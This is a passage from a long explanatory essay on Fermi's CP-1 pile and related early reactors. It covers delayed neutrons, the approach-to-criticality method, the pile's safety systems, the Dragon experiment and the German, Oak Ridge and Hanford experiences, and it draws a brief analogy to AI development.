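For CP-1, the team tested nine lots or groups of lots of AGOT graphite, along with the other brands. Corrected to the same density, the diffusion lengths ran from 43.8 centimeters in the worst graphite to 51.7 in the best. The builders put the two best lots, 10 and 11, and some of lot 14 in the core, where purity mattered most. The rest of the AGOT went around them in a rough sphere, with Speer graphite outside that. The poorest graphite went on the very outside, mostly in places with no uranium. AGOT made up about two-thirds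 of the total weight.

### Was CP-1 a first try?

In the University of Chicago's *How the first chain reaction changed science*, Roger Hildebrand, a physicist who worked on the bomb project in Berkeley as a student, says Fermi's team built and rebuilt stacks of uranium and graphite 30 times before the final test. For this reason, he objects to the idea that they succeeded on the first try.

His figure agrees well with the 29 numbered exponential piles, although any exact count depends partly on definition. Reed found no description of piles 4 and 12, and pile 28 was a copy of pile 27. The 29 also exclude the sigma piles and several experiments at Columbia before 1942, including one in which Fermi's group put a glass bulb of uranium oxide into a tank of water. Reed counts graphite-only stacks and rebuilt piles separately and arrives at about 60 piles in the United States by the end of 1946,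 including the reactors that followed CP-1.

As Hildebrand says, CP-1 was far from the team's first experiment, but it was their first attempt at criticality. None of the thirty earlier stacks could have sustained a reaction. The team used them to take measurements, and even the disappointing ones gave them a number to improve. The risk came with the full-size pile, which official historians later called a "gamble" and "a possibly catastrophic experiment" in a densely populated area, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information.

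A shortage of material, as well as caution, led the physicists to build small piles first. According to Smyth, in early 1942 they could either build a full-size pile to the best available design or go on measuring constants and running intermediate experiments. Smyth thinks that the first option would probably have led to plutonium sooner, and that an operating pile would have answered many questions faster than small ones. The team took the second option because they did not have enough material for a full-size pile, and would not have it for nearly nine months. If they had collected hundreds of tons of the 1941 materials, the pile would have failed harmlessly, because its k would have been below 1 at any size. The shortage therefore forced them to learn how the materials would behave before they could build a pile large enough to be dangerous.

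Only three of the numbered piles, 18, 27 and 29, tested the main lattices that went into CP-1. The team used them to work out how much of each lattice a critical pile would need. The physicists needed a different experiment to learn how quickly the neutron count would climb once effective k rose above 1, and whether anyone would have time to push the cadmium back in.

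## Why do delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable?

Almost all the neutrons from a fission, called prompt neutrons, leave at once. Less than 1%, called delayed neutrons, come out seconds later, but they slow the growth of a chain reaction enough for a person to control it by hand.

### The discovery in 1939

Richard Roberts, R. C. Meyer and P. Wang discovered delayed neutrons early in 1939, soon after news of fission reached the United States. The Soviet physicists Zeldovich and Khariton (1940) describe the experiment in *Деление и цепной распад урана* ("Fission and Chain Decay of Uranium"). The team fired deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, at a lithium target, which gave off neutrons. They placed a boron-lined neutron detector a few centimeters away and surrounded both target and detector with paraffin. Without uranium, the detector stopped registering neutrons as soon as they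 turned off the beam. With a vessel of uranium nitrate between the target and the detector, it kept registering them for about a minute and a half. The count began at about one neutron per second and halved every 12.5 ± 3 seconds.

The uranium also gave off gamma rays that faded at about the same rate, so the gamma rays might have been knocking neutrons out of other nuclei. Lawrence Hafstad joined the three for an improved experiment, which showed that the neutrons came directly from the products of fission. The delayed neutrons appeared when fast or slow neutrons struck the uranium but not when neutrons of intermediate energy did, and fission follows the same pattern. Thorium, which undergoes fission less readily, gave about a quarter as many.

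It is harder to say who first saw that these neutrons would help control a chain reaction. The earliest proposals for control relied instead on the reaction's own heat to limit it. In May 1939, Adler and von Halban warned in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* that a system rich in uranium might explode. According to Zeldovich and Khariton, Adler and von Halban reached practically the same conclusions as the French physicist Francis Perrin, who wanted to mix a little cadmium into uranium oxide and water. As the mixture heats up, uranium absorbs slow neutrons less readily, while cadmium goes on absorbing them almost as well as before, so k falls.

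Zeldovich and Khariton assumed that 1% of neutrons were delayed, and remarked that even this small share would noticeably slow a reaction close to criticality. But they treated the effect as a curiosity, because they expected the reaction to grow so fast anyway that its heat would expand the uranium, lower k and hold the system at criticality. They thought special devices such as added cadmium were useless. According to the encyclopedia entry *Zeldovich, Yakov Borisovich*, however, they devoted another 1940 paper to delayed neutrons, and its conclusions are still used in the theory of reactor control.

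A Chicago group working with a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, measured how many neutrons were delayed and how quickly their numbers fell. Snell (1985), a member of the group, later described these measurements as important for controlling the chain reaction. Fermi wrote in his report on CP-1 that delayed neutrons made the pile easy to hold at a constant level, even without automatic controls.

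### Why some neutrons come late

Prompt neutrons leave within about a hundred-trillionth of a second of fission. The two fragments of the uranium nucleus still have too many neutrons to be stable, and they usually undergo beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron. Beta decay occasionally leaves a nucleus with so much energy that it emits a neutron almost immediately. This neutron's delay is therefore the time the fragment takes to undergo beta decay. Physicists call a fragment that can release a neutron this way a precursor.

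The longest-lived important precursor is bromine-87, half of which decays in about 56 seconds. Aste (2015) explains in *Die kontrollierte Kettenreaktion* ("The Controlled Chain Reaction") that about 97% of these nuclei become krypton-87. Another 2.6% release a neutron and become krypton-86, which is stable. Physicists had identified 382 precursors by 2001. They usually sort the precursors into six groups, with half-lives from about a fifth of a second to just under a minute.

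About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission are delayed, by an average of about 13 seconds. Aste uses an older value of 0.64%, and newer measurements favor 0.665%, with an uncertainty of about 0.02 percentage points.

### How fast would a pile grow with only prompt neutrons?

A reactor's period is the time in which its neutron level grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Fermi called it the relaxation time. If every neutron were prompt and lived for an average time ℓ, the number of neutrons would grow by a fraction k − 1 in each interval ℓ. (From here on, k means effective k.) The period T would then be:

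T = ℓ / (k − 1)

The graphite measurements give a rough value for ℓ. Slow neutrons travel a little under 3 centimeters between collisions with carbon nuclei, and their diffusion length is about 50 centimeters, so a neutron zigzags for about 27 meters before carbon absorbs it. At 2,200 meters per second, that takes about 12 milliseconds. But in CP-1's oxide lattice, the graphite absorbed only 13% of the slow neutrons, because the uranium usually absorbed them first. The average lifetime was therefore about 13% of 12 milliseconds, or roughly 1.5 milliseconds. Neutrons in many commercial reactors have much shorter lifetimes, between 0.01 and 0.1 milliseconds according to Aste.

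If all the neutrons in CP-1 had been prompt, its k of 1.0006 would have given a period of 0.0015 / 0.0006, or about 2.5 seconds. The neutron level would have doubled every 1.7 seconds and grown by a factor of more than 20 billion in a minute.

### How 0.65% of the neutrons set the pace

Delayed neutrons are few, but each takes thousands of times longer than a prompt neutron to contribute to the chain reaction. If 99.35% of neutrons take 1.5 milliseconds and 0.65% take 13 seconds, the average is about 0.086 seconds, nearly 60 times the prompt lifetime. Dividing 0.086 seconds by 0.0006 gives a period of about 143 seconds.

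This is a slight overestimate. When a pile is growing, the delayed neutrons that arrive now come from fissions that happened when it had fewer neutrons, so they make up less than 0.65% of the current supply. Aste allows for this by following the number of neutrons, n, and the number of precursors, C, separately. Let β be the delayed share and τ the average delay. When k is close to 1, the equations are approximately:

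dn/dt = (k − 1 − β)n/ℓ + C/τ

dC/dt = βn/ℓ − C/τ

The first equation includes only the growth that prompt neutrons can produce, and then adds the neutrons that the precursors release. In the second, fissions create new precursors while existing ones decay. After a short time, n and C grow at the same rate, in proportion to e^(t/T). Substituting this into the second equation gives C in terms of n, and putting the result into the first gives:

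k − 1 = ℓ/T + βτ/(T + τ)

For a slowly growing pile, ℓ/T is tiny. Leaving it out gives a simple formula for the period:

T = τ(β − (k − 1)) / (k − 1)

For CP-1 this is 13 × 0.0059 / 0.0006, or about 128 seconds. Fermi recorded a period of "about two minutes". His doubling time of about a minute implies a period of 87 seconds, so his figures are approximate. The agreement may not be an independent test of the formula, because he could have calculated k from the period.

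The prompt neutrons in CP-1 could not sustain the reaction on their own, because without delayed neutrons each generation would have been only about 0.994 times as large as the one before. Chains started by delayed neutrons therefore averaged about 170 neutrons and usually died out within a fraction of a second. The precursors kept starting new chains, as the radium and beryllium source had done in the exponential piles. The neutron level could keep rising only as more precursors built up and decayed, which took time.

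If k suddenly rises from 1 to 1.0006, the prompt chains become longer at once. The neutron level rises by about 10% in a fraction of a second, then climbs slowly. The first rise is called the prompt jump (Romero Barrientos, 2021, *Time-dependent Monte Carlo in fissile systems with beta-delayed neutron precursors*).

The slow climb made CP-1 easy to run. An operator pulled the last cadmium strip fully out, waited a few minutes for the neutron level to reach the desired value, and pushed the strip back to about its critical position, at which point the instruments steadied at once. Small errors in position hardly mattered, because with one of the control strips a centimeter from its critical position, the period was nearly four hours. To keep the level constant, the operator only had to move the strip a centimeter or two occasionally, mainly because changes in atmospheric pressure altered k.

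### What happens at prompt critical

The reaction grows slowly only while k − 1 is smaller than β. When k reaches about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and the reactor is prompt critical. Delayed neutrons still arrive, but their delay no longer limits how fast the reaction grows.

The table gives the period at different values of k, calculated from the full formula with β = 0.0065 and τ = 13 seconds. The last column is for a reactor with a neutron lifetime of 0.1 milliseconds, the upper end of Aste's range for commercial reactors.

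| k | Graphite pile if all neutrons were prompt | Graphite pile with delayed neutrons | Reactor with a 0.1-millisecond lifetime and delayed neutrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 2.5 s | 130 s | 130 s |
| 1.001 | 1.5 s | 73 s | 72 s |
| 1.003 | 0.5 s | 16 s | 15 s |
| 1.005 | 0.3 s | 5 s | 4 s |
| 1.0065 (prompt critical) | 0.2 s | 1.9 s | 0.5 s |
| 1.01 | 0.15 s | 0.4 s | 0.03 s |

Well below prompt critical, the prompt lifetime makes almost no difference, because the decay of the precursors limits how fast the power rises. Fermi's team could therefore predict the period without knowing the lifetime accurately. Above prompt critical, the lifetime matters a great deal. At a k of 1.01, power in the reactor in the last column grows about 14 times as fast as in the graphite pile.

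The formula treats all precursors as having the same average delay, but those that decay quickly matter more when the reaction is growing quickly. Near the limit, at 1.005 or 1.0065, real periods are therefore shorter than the table's. The period also shrinks faster than k's excess over 1 grows. Going from 1.0006 to 1.005 multiplies the excess by about 8 but divides the period by about 26.

If CP-1 had reached a k of 1.01 while running at 200 watts, the highest power it ever produced, its power would have risen a millionfold in about 6 seconds unless something stopped it. That would be 200 megawatts in a pile with no cooling system. An operator could not have counted on pushing in a cadmium strip by hand in that time. The safety rods might have stopped the rise, since they dropped in automatically when the neutron level passed a set limit. If they had failed, the heat would have wrecked the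 pile and could have spread radioactive material around the neighborhood.

The pile would not have exploded like an atomic bomb. In a bomb, a generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second, and each fission causes about two more. Most of the energy comes out within about a millionth of a second, before the material has time to fly apart. Generations in a graphite pile last about 150,000 times as long, so the pile would begin to expand, melt or break up when only a tiny part of its uranium had split. Zeldovich and Khariton explained that expansion tends to end a reaction because the critical mass is inversely proportional to the square of the density. A system just above criticality when cold can therefore fall below it as it expands.

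### The Dragon experiment

Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, deliberately went past prompt critical in early 1945. According to the laboratory's report on the experiment, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, every earlier reactor had depended partly on delayed neutrons, which made it easy to control. A bomb has to work without them, and Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission in 1938, wanted to see whether a reaction on prompt neutrons alone would grow as fast as theory predicted.

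In *Critical Assemblies*, Kimpland, Grove and colleagues (2021) reconstruct the experiment and reprint Frisch's 1969 talk about it. Frisch proposed the experiment in October 1944 to a council that included Fermi and the physicist Richard Feynman. Fermi reportedly nodded with pleasure. Feynman compared the idea to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon, and the machine became known as the Dragon.

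Frisch's group built a stack of small uranium hydride bricks, enriched to 71 to 75% uranium-235, on a steel table. The stack was slightly subcritical and had a hole through the middle. The group dropped a slug of the same material through the hole from the top of a frame about 6 meters high. For a few milliseconds, the slug and the stack together were past prompt critical. Then the slug fell out of the stack and the reaction died away.

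The group approached this point in stages. They first took measurements with the assembly subcritical to find how much the slug would raise k at each point of its fall. Before each day's work they made dummy drops to check the slug's speed, and found that friction always slowed it by about 1%. They also tilted the tower slightly so that the slug slid down its guides instead of falling freely between them, because even a very small sideways movement greatly changed the size of the burst.

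The largest bursts released more than 10^15 neutrons within 3 milliseconds, with a peak power of 20,000 kilowatts. The uranium heated at 2,000 °C per second, which over 3 milliseconds comes to only about 6 °C. According to Frisch, the bursts lasted about as long as the group had predicted from nuclear data, and the agreement with theory was very good. In the first version, a layer of beryllium oxide around the uranium unexpectedly supplied a substantial number of extra neutrons, because a fast neutron can knock another one out of a beryllium nucleus.

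Delayed neutrons did play a part between drops. The size of a burst depended on how many neutrons were present when it began. By dropping the slug repeatedly, the group built up precursors from earlier bursts, and the delayed neutrons from these precursors meant that the next burst began with more neutrons.

No operator could have responded during a burst, so the group controlled the Dragon by deciding in advance how far above prompt critical it would go and letting gravity end the reaction. Frisch said that if the slug had stuck, the result would have been a bomb of extremely low efficiency, and the people there would probably have been wise to "clear out fast".

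Two members of the group later died after causing similar bursts by accident. Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy blocks around a piece of bomb material when one slipped from his hands. Louis Slotin was holding two pieces apart with a makeshift tool, perhaps a screwdriver, when it slipped. Frisch thought the material in Daghlian's accident had probably expanded, which stopped the reaction before it released more energy, but Daghlian had already received a fatal dose of radiation.

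### Luck and foresight

Delayed neutrons exist because a few fission fragments happen to have enough energy after beta decay to release a neutron, not because anyone designed them. Without them, a pile like CP-1 would need a k no more than about 0.0000125 above 1 to have a period of at least two minutes. Judging by the four-hour period that Fermi recorded, moving one control strip by 2 centimeters changed k by about that much. He had to move a strip by a centimeter or two to compensate for the weather. Someone might still have run such a pile with fast automatic controls, but with far less room for error.

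Delayed neutrons were good fortune, but the team had the foresight to learn about them before relying on them. A team that had never heard of delayed neutrons would have seen the same slow growth at k = 1.0006, but might have taken it for the natural pace of a chain reaction. They would have had little reason to expect that raising k by another 1% would make the reaction grow hundreds of times faster. Fermi's team knew roughly how far they could raise k before the growth stopped being slow. Likewise, a slow start in AI is reassuring only to people who know how long it will last.

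CP-1's builders did not need to know precisely where prompt criticality began. Zeldovich and Khariton's figure of 1% for the delayed fraction would have put it at a k of about 1.01 instead of 1.0065, overstating the safe range by half. But CP-1's excess of 0.0006 was less than a tenth of the range on either figure.

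## How was the pile brought to criticality, and how good were the predictions?

Fermi's team used a procedure that physicists now call the approach to criticality. They added material in steps, measured the neutrons after each step, and used the readings to work out how much more material would bring k to 1. According to UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*, Fermi began explaining the necessary measurements in weekly lectures in September 1942, two months before construction of the pile began.

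From 16 November, Walter Zinn ran the day construction shift and Herbert Anderson ran the night shift. Anderson recalls in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* that they had no blueprints. Each day they took Fermi a sketch of the layers they had finished and agreed with him on what to add next. When a large batch of good uranium metal arrived from Ames, Iowa, well into the work, they changed the plan at once to use it. The metal core ended up neither spherical nor quite central, but Anderson says this didn't matter.

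### The nightly readings

Once the pile had 15 layers, the crew measured its neutrons at the end of every shift with a counter in a slot in the 11th layer. They also left an indium foil near the center each night and measured its radioactivity the next morning. The pile needed no added neutron source, because the few uranium nuclei that split on their own supplied enough neutrons.

In a subcritical pile, each of these neutrons starts a chain that dies out. Counting the first neutron, the chain contains 1 + k + k² + … neutrons on average, which adds up to 1/(1 − k). That is 10 neutrons at a k of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The neutron count therefore rises steeply near criticality, and it is hard to tell from the curve where it will become infinite. The reciprocal of the count is much easier to use, because it falls to zero at the same point.

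Fermi also had to allow for the pile's growth, because a bigger pile contains more uranium, so more nuclei split on their own, and the neutrons take longer to escape. If infinite-lattice k were exactly 1, the foil's activity A at the center of a sphere would be proportional to the square of the radius R, so R²/A would stay constant as the pile grew. If k is above 1, R²/A falls as the pile grows and reaches zero when the pile becomes critical. Fermi therefore plotted R²/A against the number of layers.

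The unfinished pile was a sphere with its top missing, so Fermi replaced it in his calculations with a flattened ellipsoid of about the same shape. If the ellipsoid's half-widths in the three directions are a, b and c, its effective radius R is given by:

3/R² = 1/a² + 1/b² + 1/c²

The table shows some of the readings in Fermi's report.

| Layers | Foil activity A (counts a minute) | Effective radius R (cm) | R²/A |
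|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 225 | 229 |
| 41 | 850 | 288 | 98 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 308 | 70 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 317 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 |
| 57 | rises without limit | 356 | none |

The simplest forecast draws a straight line through two readings and extends it to zero. Between layers 45 and 47, R²/A fell by 18, or 9 per layer. At that rate, the remaining 52 would fall to zero in another 5.8 layers, so the pile would become critical at about layer 53. The same method applied to later readings predicts criticality at a higher layer.

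| Readings used | Fall in R²/A per layer | Forecast critical layer |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 45 and 47 | 9.0 | 52.8 |
| Layers 47 and 51 | 6.75 | 54.7 |
| Layers 51 and 54 | 5.2 | 55.8 |

Fermi drew a curve through all the readings and put the critical point at about layer 56.

These forecasts erred on the safe side, putting criticality earlier than it came. Above the middle of the sphere, each layer raised k by less than the one below because it was smaller, farther from the center and generally made of poorer material. If later layers had raised k by more than earlier ones, straight-line extrapolation would have put criticality later than it came.

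The earliest readings were also much less reliable. Extrapolating from the readings at layers 15 and 19 gives criticality at layer 37, while using layers 19 and 23 gives layer 68, 12 layers too late. Neither forecast could have done much harm, since the pile was then less than half built and the crew was adding only three or four layers a day between measurements.

Well before the pile could become critical, the crew began keeping cadmium strips in it. They nailed each sheet of cadmium to a flat piece of wood, slid it into a slot in the graphite, and padlocked it there. Only Zinn and Anderson had keys. Once a day they took strips out, with precautions, to see how close the pile was to criticality.

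On the night of 1 December, Anderson's crew finished layer 57, removed all the strips but one and took a count. The count showed that removing the last strip would make the pile critical. Anderson was tempted to pull it out and be the first person to start a chain reaction, but Fermi had foreseen this and made him promise not to, so he locked all the strips back in.

### 2 December, step by step

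The U.S. Department of Energy history gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the next day. At 9:45 a.m. Fermi ordered the electrically driven rods out. Shortly after 10, Zinn withdrew an emergency rod the team called Zip. That left the rod Weil controlled by hand, which was marked to show how much of it was still inside the pile.

At 10:37 Weil pulled the rod out to the 13-foot mark. The counters sped up and a pen recording the neutron level began to climb. Fermi pointed to where on the chart the pen would level off, and a few minutes later it did. Weil moved the rod another foot, then six inches at 11:00, and twice more by 11:25. After each move the neutron level rose and settled where Fermi had predicted.

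While k was below 1, Fermi could extrapolate as before, using the rod's position instead of the number of layers. After each step, he used a six-inch slide rule to compare the count with his prediction and calculate what the next step would do. Anderson says the predictions became more certain as the rod came out.

Fermi then had the automatic rod put back and withdrawn again as a check. At 11:35 it tripped because its trip level had been set too low, which stopped the experiment early. This was the only mishap of the day, and it did not come from an error in the physics. Fermi said he was hungry and sent everyone to lunch.

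They started again after 2 p.m. Weil pulled the rod out another foot at 2:50 and six inches at about 3:20, and both times the neutron level settled. Fermi then asked for one more foot and told Compton that this time the trace would keep climbing. For several minutes he calculated how fast the level was rising. It was growing by the same factor over equal intervals, so the curve was exponential and the reaction was sustaining itself. The comment "We're cooking!" appears in the team's record of the pile's response to the rods, which is among the National Archives' *Manhattan Project Notebook (1942)* pages.

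Accounts differ on how the run ended. According to Anderson and the Department of Energy history, Fermi called "Zip in" and Zinn then released the emergency rod. Fermi wrote in his report that the automatic safety device operated when the pile reached about half a watt. In either case, the neutron level dropped at once.

Fermi's report, the best authority, gives a doubling time of one minute. Some accounts give two minutes, which may come from confusing the doubling time with the period.

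At one doubling a minute, the neutron level would have grown about 130,000-fold in the 17 minutes between the official start and the shutdown. Fermi's formula for the pile's power implies a much smaller rise, because it equates half a watt with about 2.2 million counts a minute on a foil at the center, only about 175 times the reading at layer 54. At one doubling a minute, that rise would take less than eight minutes. Either the pile ran for less time than the official times imply, or the neutron level grew more slowly because part of Weil's rod was still inside. The second explanation is plausible because the withdrawals of known length after the 13-foot mark total only four feet.

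Much of the day was a demonstration. Anderson, who stood next to Fermi, said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Herbert Anderson's Interview (1965)* that Fermi was "very much the showman" and wanted to show how thoroughly he understood the pile. Fermi had prepared a chart beforehand. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont was watching, and his opinion would strongly influence the company's decision on whether to build the plutonium reactors. The predictions that impressed the audience were accurate, but each extrapolated only a small step from a measurement made a few minutes earlier.

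During the 200-watt run on 12 December, radiation exposure reached about 50 milliroentgens a minute near the pile and 0.05 on the nearest sidewalk. The team hardly used their automatic circuit for keeping the power steady, because manual control was enough. The faults they found were in the equipment. For example, the jolt of a safety rod dropping into the pile could disturb the setting of the regulating rod.

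### How accurate were the predictions?

The finished pile was roughly an ellipsoid with a half-height of 309 centimeters and a half-width of 388. Its effective radius was therefore about 355 centimeters, which corresponds to a B² of 78.3 millionths per square centimeter.

Fermi compared this with the value implied by the small test piles. He weighted the B² of each lattice by that lattice's influence on the whole pile, which was 39.2% for the metal, 53.5% for the oxide in the purer graphite and 6.6% for the oxide in Speer graphite. The weighted average was 73.4, including a small correction for the outermost material.

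| | From the test piles | From CP-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average B² (millionths per cm²) | 73.4 | 78.3 |
| Critical radius | 367 cm | 355 cm |

The test piles overestimated the radius by about 3% and the volume by about 10%. Fermi concluded that their values of k were 0.003 or 0.004 too low. He made this comparison afterward, using the arrangement the crew had actually built, so it shows how accurate the test-pile measurements were, not how well anyone had forecast the finished pile.

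The 3% error was small but in the dangerous direction, because the pile needed less material than the test piles implied. If the team had trusted the test piles, built to a radius of 367 centimeters and then pulled out all the cadmium, k would have been about 1.003. By the formula for delayed neutrons, the period would have been about 14 seconds instead of two minutes, though k would still have been only about halfway from critical to prompt critical.

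The original design left much more room for error. It called for a sphere 26 feet across with about 75 layers, including an outer foot of graphite without uranium. The designers expected it to hold about 22,300 lumps of uranium, while the pile the crew built held 19,480. For a complete sphere with the same average lattice and no cadmium, the leakage formula gives a k of nearly 1.01, which is beyond prompt critical. Poorer material in the top layers would have lowered k somewhat.

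The team planned to check the sphere as they built it. According to the Department of Energy history, the first estimates of critical size were pessimistic, and measurements had shown before the pile was half built that it could be smaller. The design was generous in size because the team also worried that the pile would not work at all. For the same reason, they built it inside a square balloon, which Goodyear made from rubberized cloth without knowing its purpose. If the pile had fallen short of criticality, they could have sealed the balloon and pumped out the air, or replaced it with carbon dioxide, to stop nitrogen from absorbing neutrons. They never needed to, and left one side open.

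Fermi knew from theory which quantity to plot and why it should reach zero, but he needed readings from CP-1 itself to locate the critical point precisely. According to the Department of Energy history, he could predict it "almost to the exact brick" days in advance. His published readings support a precision closer to one layer, or about 700 bricks on average. The readings up to layer 51 give a forecast of about layer 55, and those up to layer 54 give 56.

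Anderson remembered that there were "really no surprises at all, which is unusual". He said that he, Zinn, Weil and Fermi had each calculated the pile's behavior independently. In *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, Fermi wrote that the measurements during construction were if anything "a little bit better than predicted by calculations", meaning that k was higher than calculated. This discrepancy could have been a hazard if the team had not taken measurements as they built.

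### How far could the reaction have gone?

The crew stopped building about one layer past the critical size, so k could not exceed about 1.0006 even with all the cadmium out. Withdrawing the wrong rod, or all of them, could still have been dangerous if nobody corrected the mistake, but the crew would have had minutes to do so.

By a rough estimate from the readings, five more layers would have made the pile prompt critical, which was more than a day's work at the crew's usual pace. Near the top, each layer added about 4 centimeters to the effective radius, which raises k by about 0.0012 by the leakage formula, and k had to rise from 1.0006 to 1.0065. Fermi's figures suggest that the last layer may have added only about half as much, in which case the number of layers needed would be closer to ten.

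Changes other than new layers could also raise k. Pumping out the air would have raised it by about 1%, enough to take the finished pile past prompt critical with the cadmium out. Cooling the pile had a much smaller effect, which the team later measured by opening a window to let in winter air.

The team had several ways to stop the reaction.

| System | How it worked | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
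| Cadmium strips | An operator pushed them in by hand | An order from Fermi |
| Automatic safety rod | A weight pulled it in within about two seconds | Too many neutrons at any of three detectors, or a loss of current |
| Zip | A weight pulled it in when someone released a rope | Zinn letting go |
| Cadmium solution | Three men on a platform above the pile would pour it in | Failure of the rods |

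A motor-driven regulating rod would also move in when the automatic system tripped, but this took about 20 seconds. Circuits prevented anyone from withdrawing the automatic safety rod unless the neutron level was low. Each group rehearsed its part before the experiment began.

Norman Hilberry stood on the balcony with an axe, ready to cut the rope that held Zip. This was the best-known precaution, but probably the least important. Hilberry later told Argonne National Laboratory that he had felt "silly as hell", because everyone knew the scientific work was sound. Anderson called the axe a joke and regarded Zinn's rod as the serious safeguard.

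These systems operated independently, but all of them worked by absorbing neutrons, and all needed the reaction to grow slowly enough for them to act. With a period of two minutes, the neutron level rises by less than 2% in the two seconds the automatic rod took to go in. At a k of 1.01, it would have risen more than a hundredfold in that time. Stopping at layer 57 therefore kept the pile slow enough for every other safeguard to work.

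Compton had approved the site after hearing Fermi's analysis. Anderson quotes him as still worrying that some unforeseen phenomenon might appear when nuclear energy was released on a scale nobody had handled before. He did not see how the pile could explode like an atomic bomb, but it could have released intolerable radiation in the city. He chose not to consult the university's president, who he thought could not judge the danger and would have had to refuse. No outside body checked the team's judgment about the precautions.

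The engineers who built the controls later wrote that they had made them elaborate because they knew so little about how the pile would behave. Once it was running, they found they could simplify the controls.

### From CP-1 to standard practice

Physicists still use the method that Fermi established at CP-1. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) describes how Los Alamos used a version of it in 1944 and 1945 to study uranium-235 and plutonium for the first atomic bombs. The National Criticality Experiments Research Center in Nevada uses a similar method today.

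In the usual version, an experimenter first counts neutrons from a source with no nuclear fuel present, then adds fuel in steps and divides each new count by the first. The result is the multiplication, M, which equals 1/(1 − k). A graph of 1/M against the amount of fuel falls to zero at the critical mass.

This works without correction only if the source, the detector's efficiency and its view of the experiment stay the same throughout, so that any change in the count comes from multiplication. At CP-1 the source grew with the pile because the uranium was the source, so Fermi had to include R² in his plot.

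Hutchinson and colleagues also show how much forecasts improve near criticality. They used wartime measurements on enriched uranium spheres to estimate the critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235, which modern data put at about 46 kilograms. The spheres ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 inches across, and even the largest weighed about 14 or 15 kilograms. Estimates from the smallest spheres varied widely, while those from the larger ones were closer to each other and to the modern value.

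## Where did the same physics fail to prevent surprises?

Several other teams used the same theory of chain reactions as Fermi and still ran into trouble. The cause was usually a wrong value for one material or an effect at high power that had not been obvious in weaker reactors, and seldom an error in the theory.

### Germany: one bad measurement

Reed counts about 20 German piles between 1940 and 1945, none of which became critical. The German physicists started from the same knowledge as the Americans, and in 1942 one of them, Kurt Diebner, had the idea of spreading lumps of uranium through a moderator, as Fermi was doing in Chicago.

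Much of the German program's difficulty goes back to January 1941, when Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured how far slow neutrons spread through a 110-centimeter sphere of supposedly pure graphite. He got a diffusion length of about 35 centimeters, but good graphite gives about 50. Absorption varies with the inverse square of this length, so his graphite appeared about twice as absorbent as good graphite. Bothe concluded that graphite would not work as a moderator. The program came to depend on heavy water from Norway, and Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply.

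Bothe's figure may have been right for the graphite he had. Reed mentions speculation that it contained boron and cadmium, which both absorb neutrons strongly. The mistake was to treat the behavior of one impure sample as a property of carbon. The physicists in Chicago tested batch after batch and pressed the manufacturers for purer graphite.

The Americans had also been lucky that their early error made graphite look better than it was, so they kept working with it and found the mistake. Bothe's result discouraged the experiments that would have corrected it. In late 1944 the Berlin group packed 10 tons of graphite around a heavy-water pile to reflect neutrons back into it. The pile multiplied neutrons better than its predecessors, but to Reed's surprise this led nobody to question Bothe's 1941 figure.

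The last German pile stood in a former wine cellar at Haigerloch. In the spring of 1945, Werner Heisenberg's group hung 664 uranium cubes on wires in a vessel and pumped in heavy water while watching the neutron count. The count rose, but the vessel filled up before the reaction could sustain itself. The group estimated that the pile needed to be about 50% larger. In 2009, Italian nuclear engineers modeled it with modern software and found a k of about 0.85. It was this low partly because the cubes were too close together. A neutron needs to travel through about 11 centimeters of heavy water to slow down, and the gaps between cubes were only 5 to 8 centimeters.

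The group had made another mistake that could have been far more dangerous. None of the German piles had a proper control system, because Heisenberg believed that a working pile would steady itself at about 800 °C. He reasoned that uranium's resonances broaden as it heats up, so it captures more neutrons. The broadening is real and helps stabilize modern reactors. Reed argues that Heisenberg relied on it far too heavily, since neutrons slow down mostly in the moderator, away from the uranium. Even if Heisenberg had been right, that temperature could have melted the pile or set off a chemical explosion.

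At Haigerloch the only emergency device was a block of cadmium that someone could throw into the pile. The subcritical piles could not have tested Heisenberg's idea, because none produced enough heat from fission. A shortage of uranium and heavy water kept the Germans from achieving a chain reaction, so they never found out what would happen once one began.

### Oak Ridge: critical with a quarter of the fuel

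The X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was a pilot plant for making plutonium. It was a graphite cube about 24 feet on a side, with 1,248 channels for slugs of uranium metal. Fermi put in the first slug on the afternoon of 3 November 1943, and the reactor became critical at 5:07 the next morning with about 30 tons loaded. According to Reed, the builders had expected to need about 60 tons, half of a full load.

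Taken at face value, they were wrong by a factor of two in the dangerous direction. But 30 tons is close to what you would expect from the CP-1 measurements. Fermi's test of the metal lattice gave a critical volume of 127 cubic meters for a sphere with nothing around it. At CP-1's spacing, that much lattice holds about 41 tons of metal. X-10 had almost the same weight of uranium per cubic meter, and the graphite in its unfilled outer part would have scattered escaping neutrons back toward the fuel, so it should have needed less than 41 tons.

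The figure of 60 tons was therefore probably a cautious allowance rather than a forecast from the best data. The designers assumed a low k to make sure the reactor would be big enough to work, but that assumption is risky when deciding how much fuel to load before checking the neutron count. CP-1's original design had the same weakness, which Fermi's method of counting neutrons at each step addresses. X-10 also had three sets of control rods, with hoppers of boron-steel balls as a backup.

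### Hanford: a reactor that switched itself off

The B reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was the first full-scale plutonium reactor. Its designers intended it to run at 250 megawatts, more than 60 times the highest power X-10 reached. It started up on 26 September 1944 and by early the next morning was running at about 9 megawatts. Within a few hours the power began to fall. The operators pulled out control rods to compensate until they had no more to pull, and by evening the reaction had stopped. The next day the reactor could run again, but then the power fell once more.

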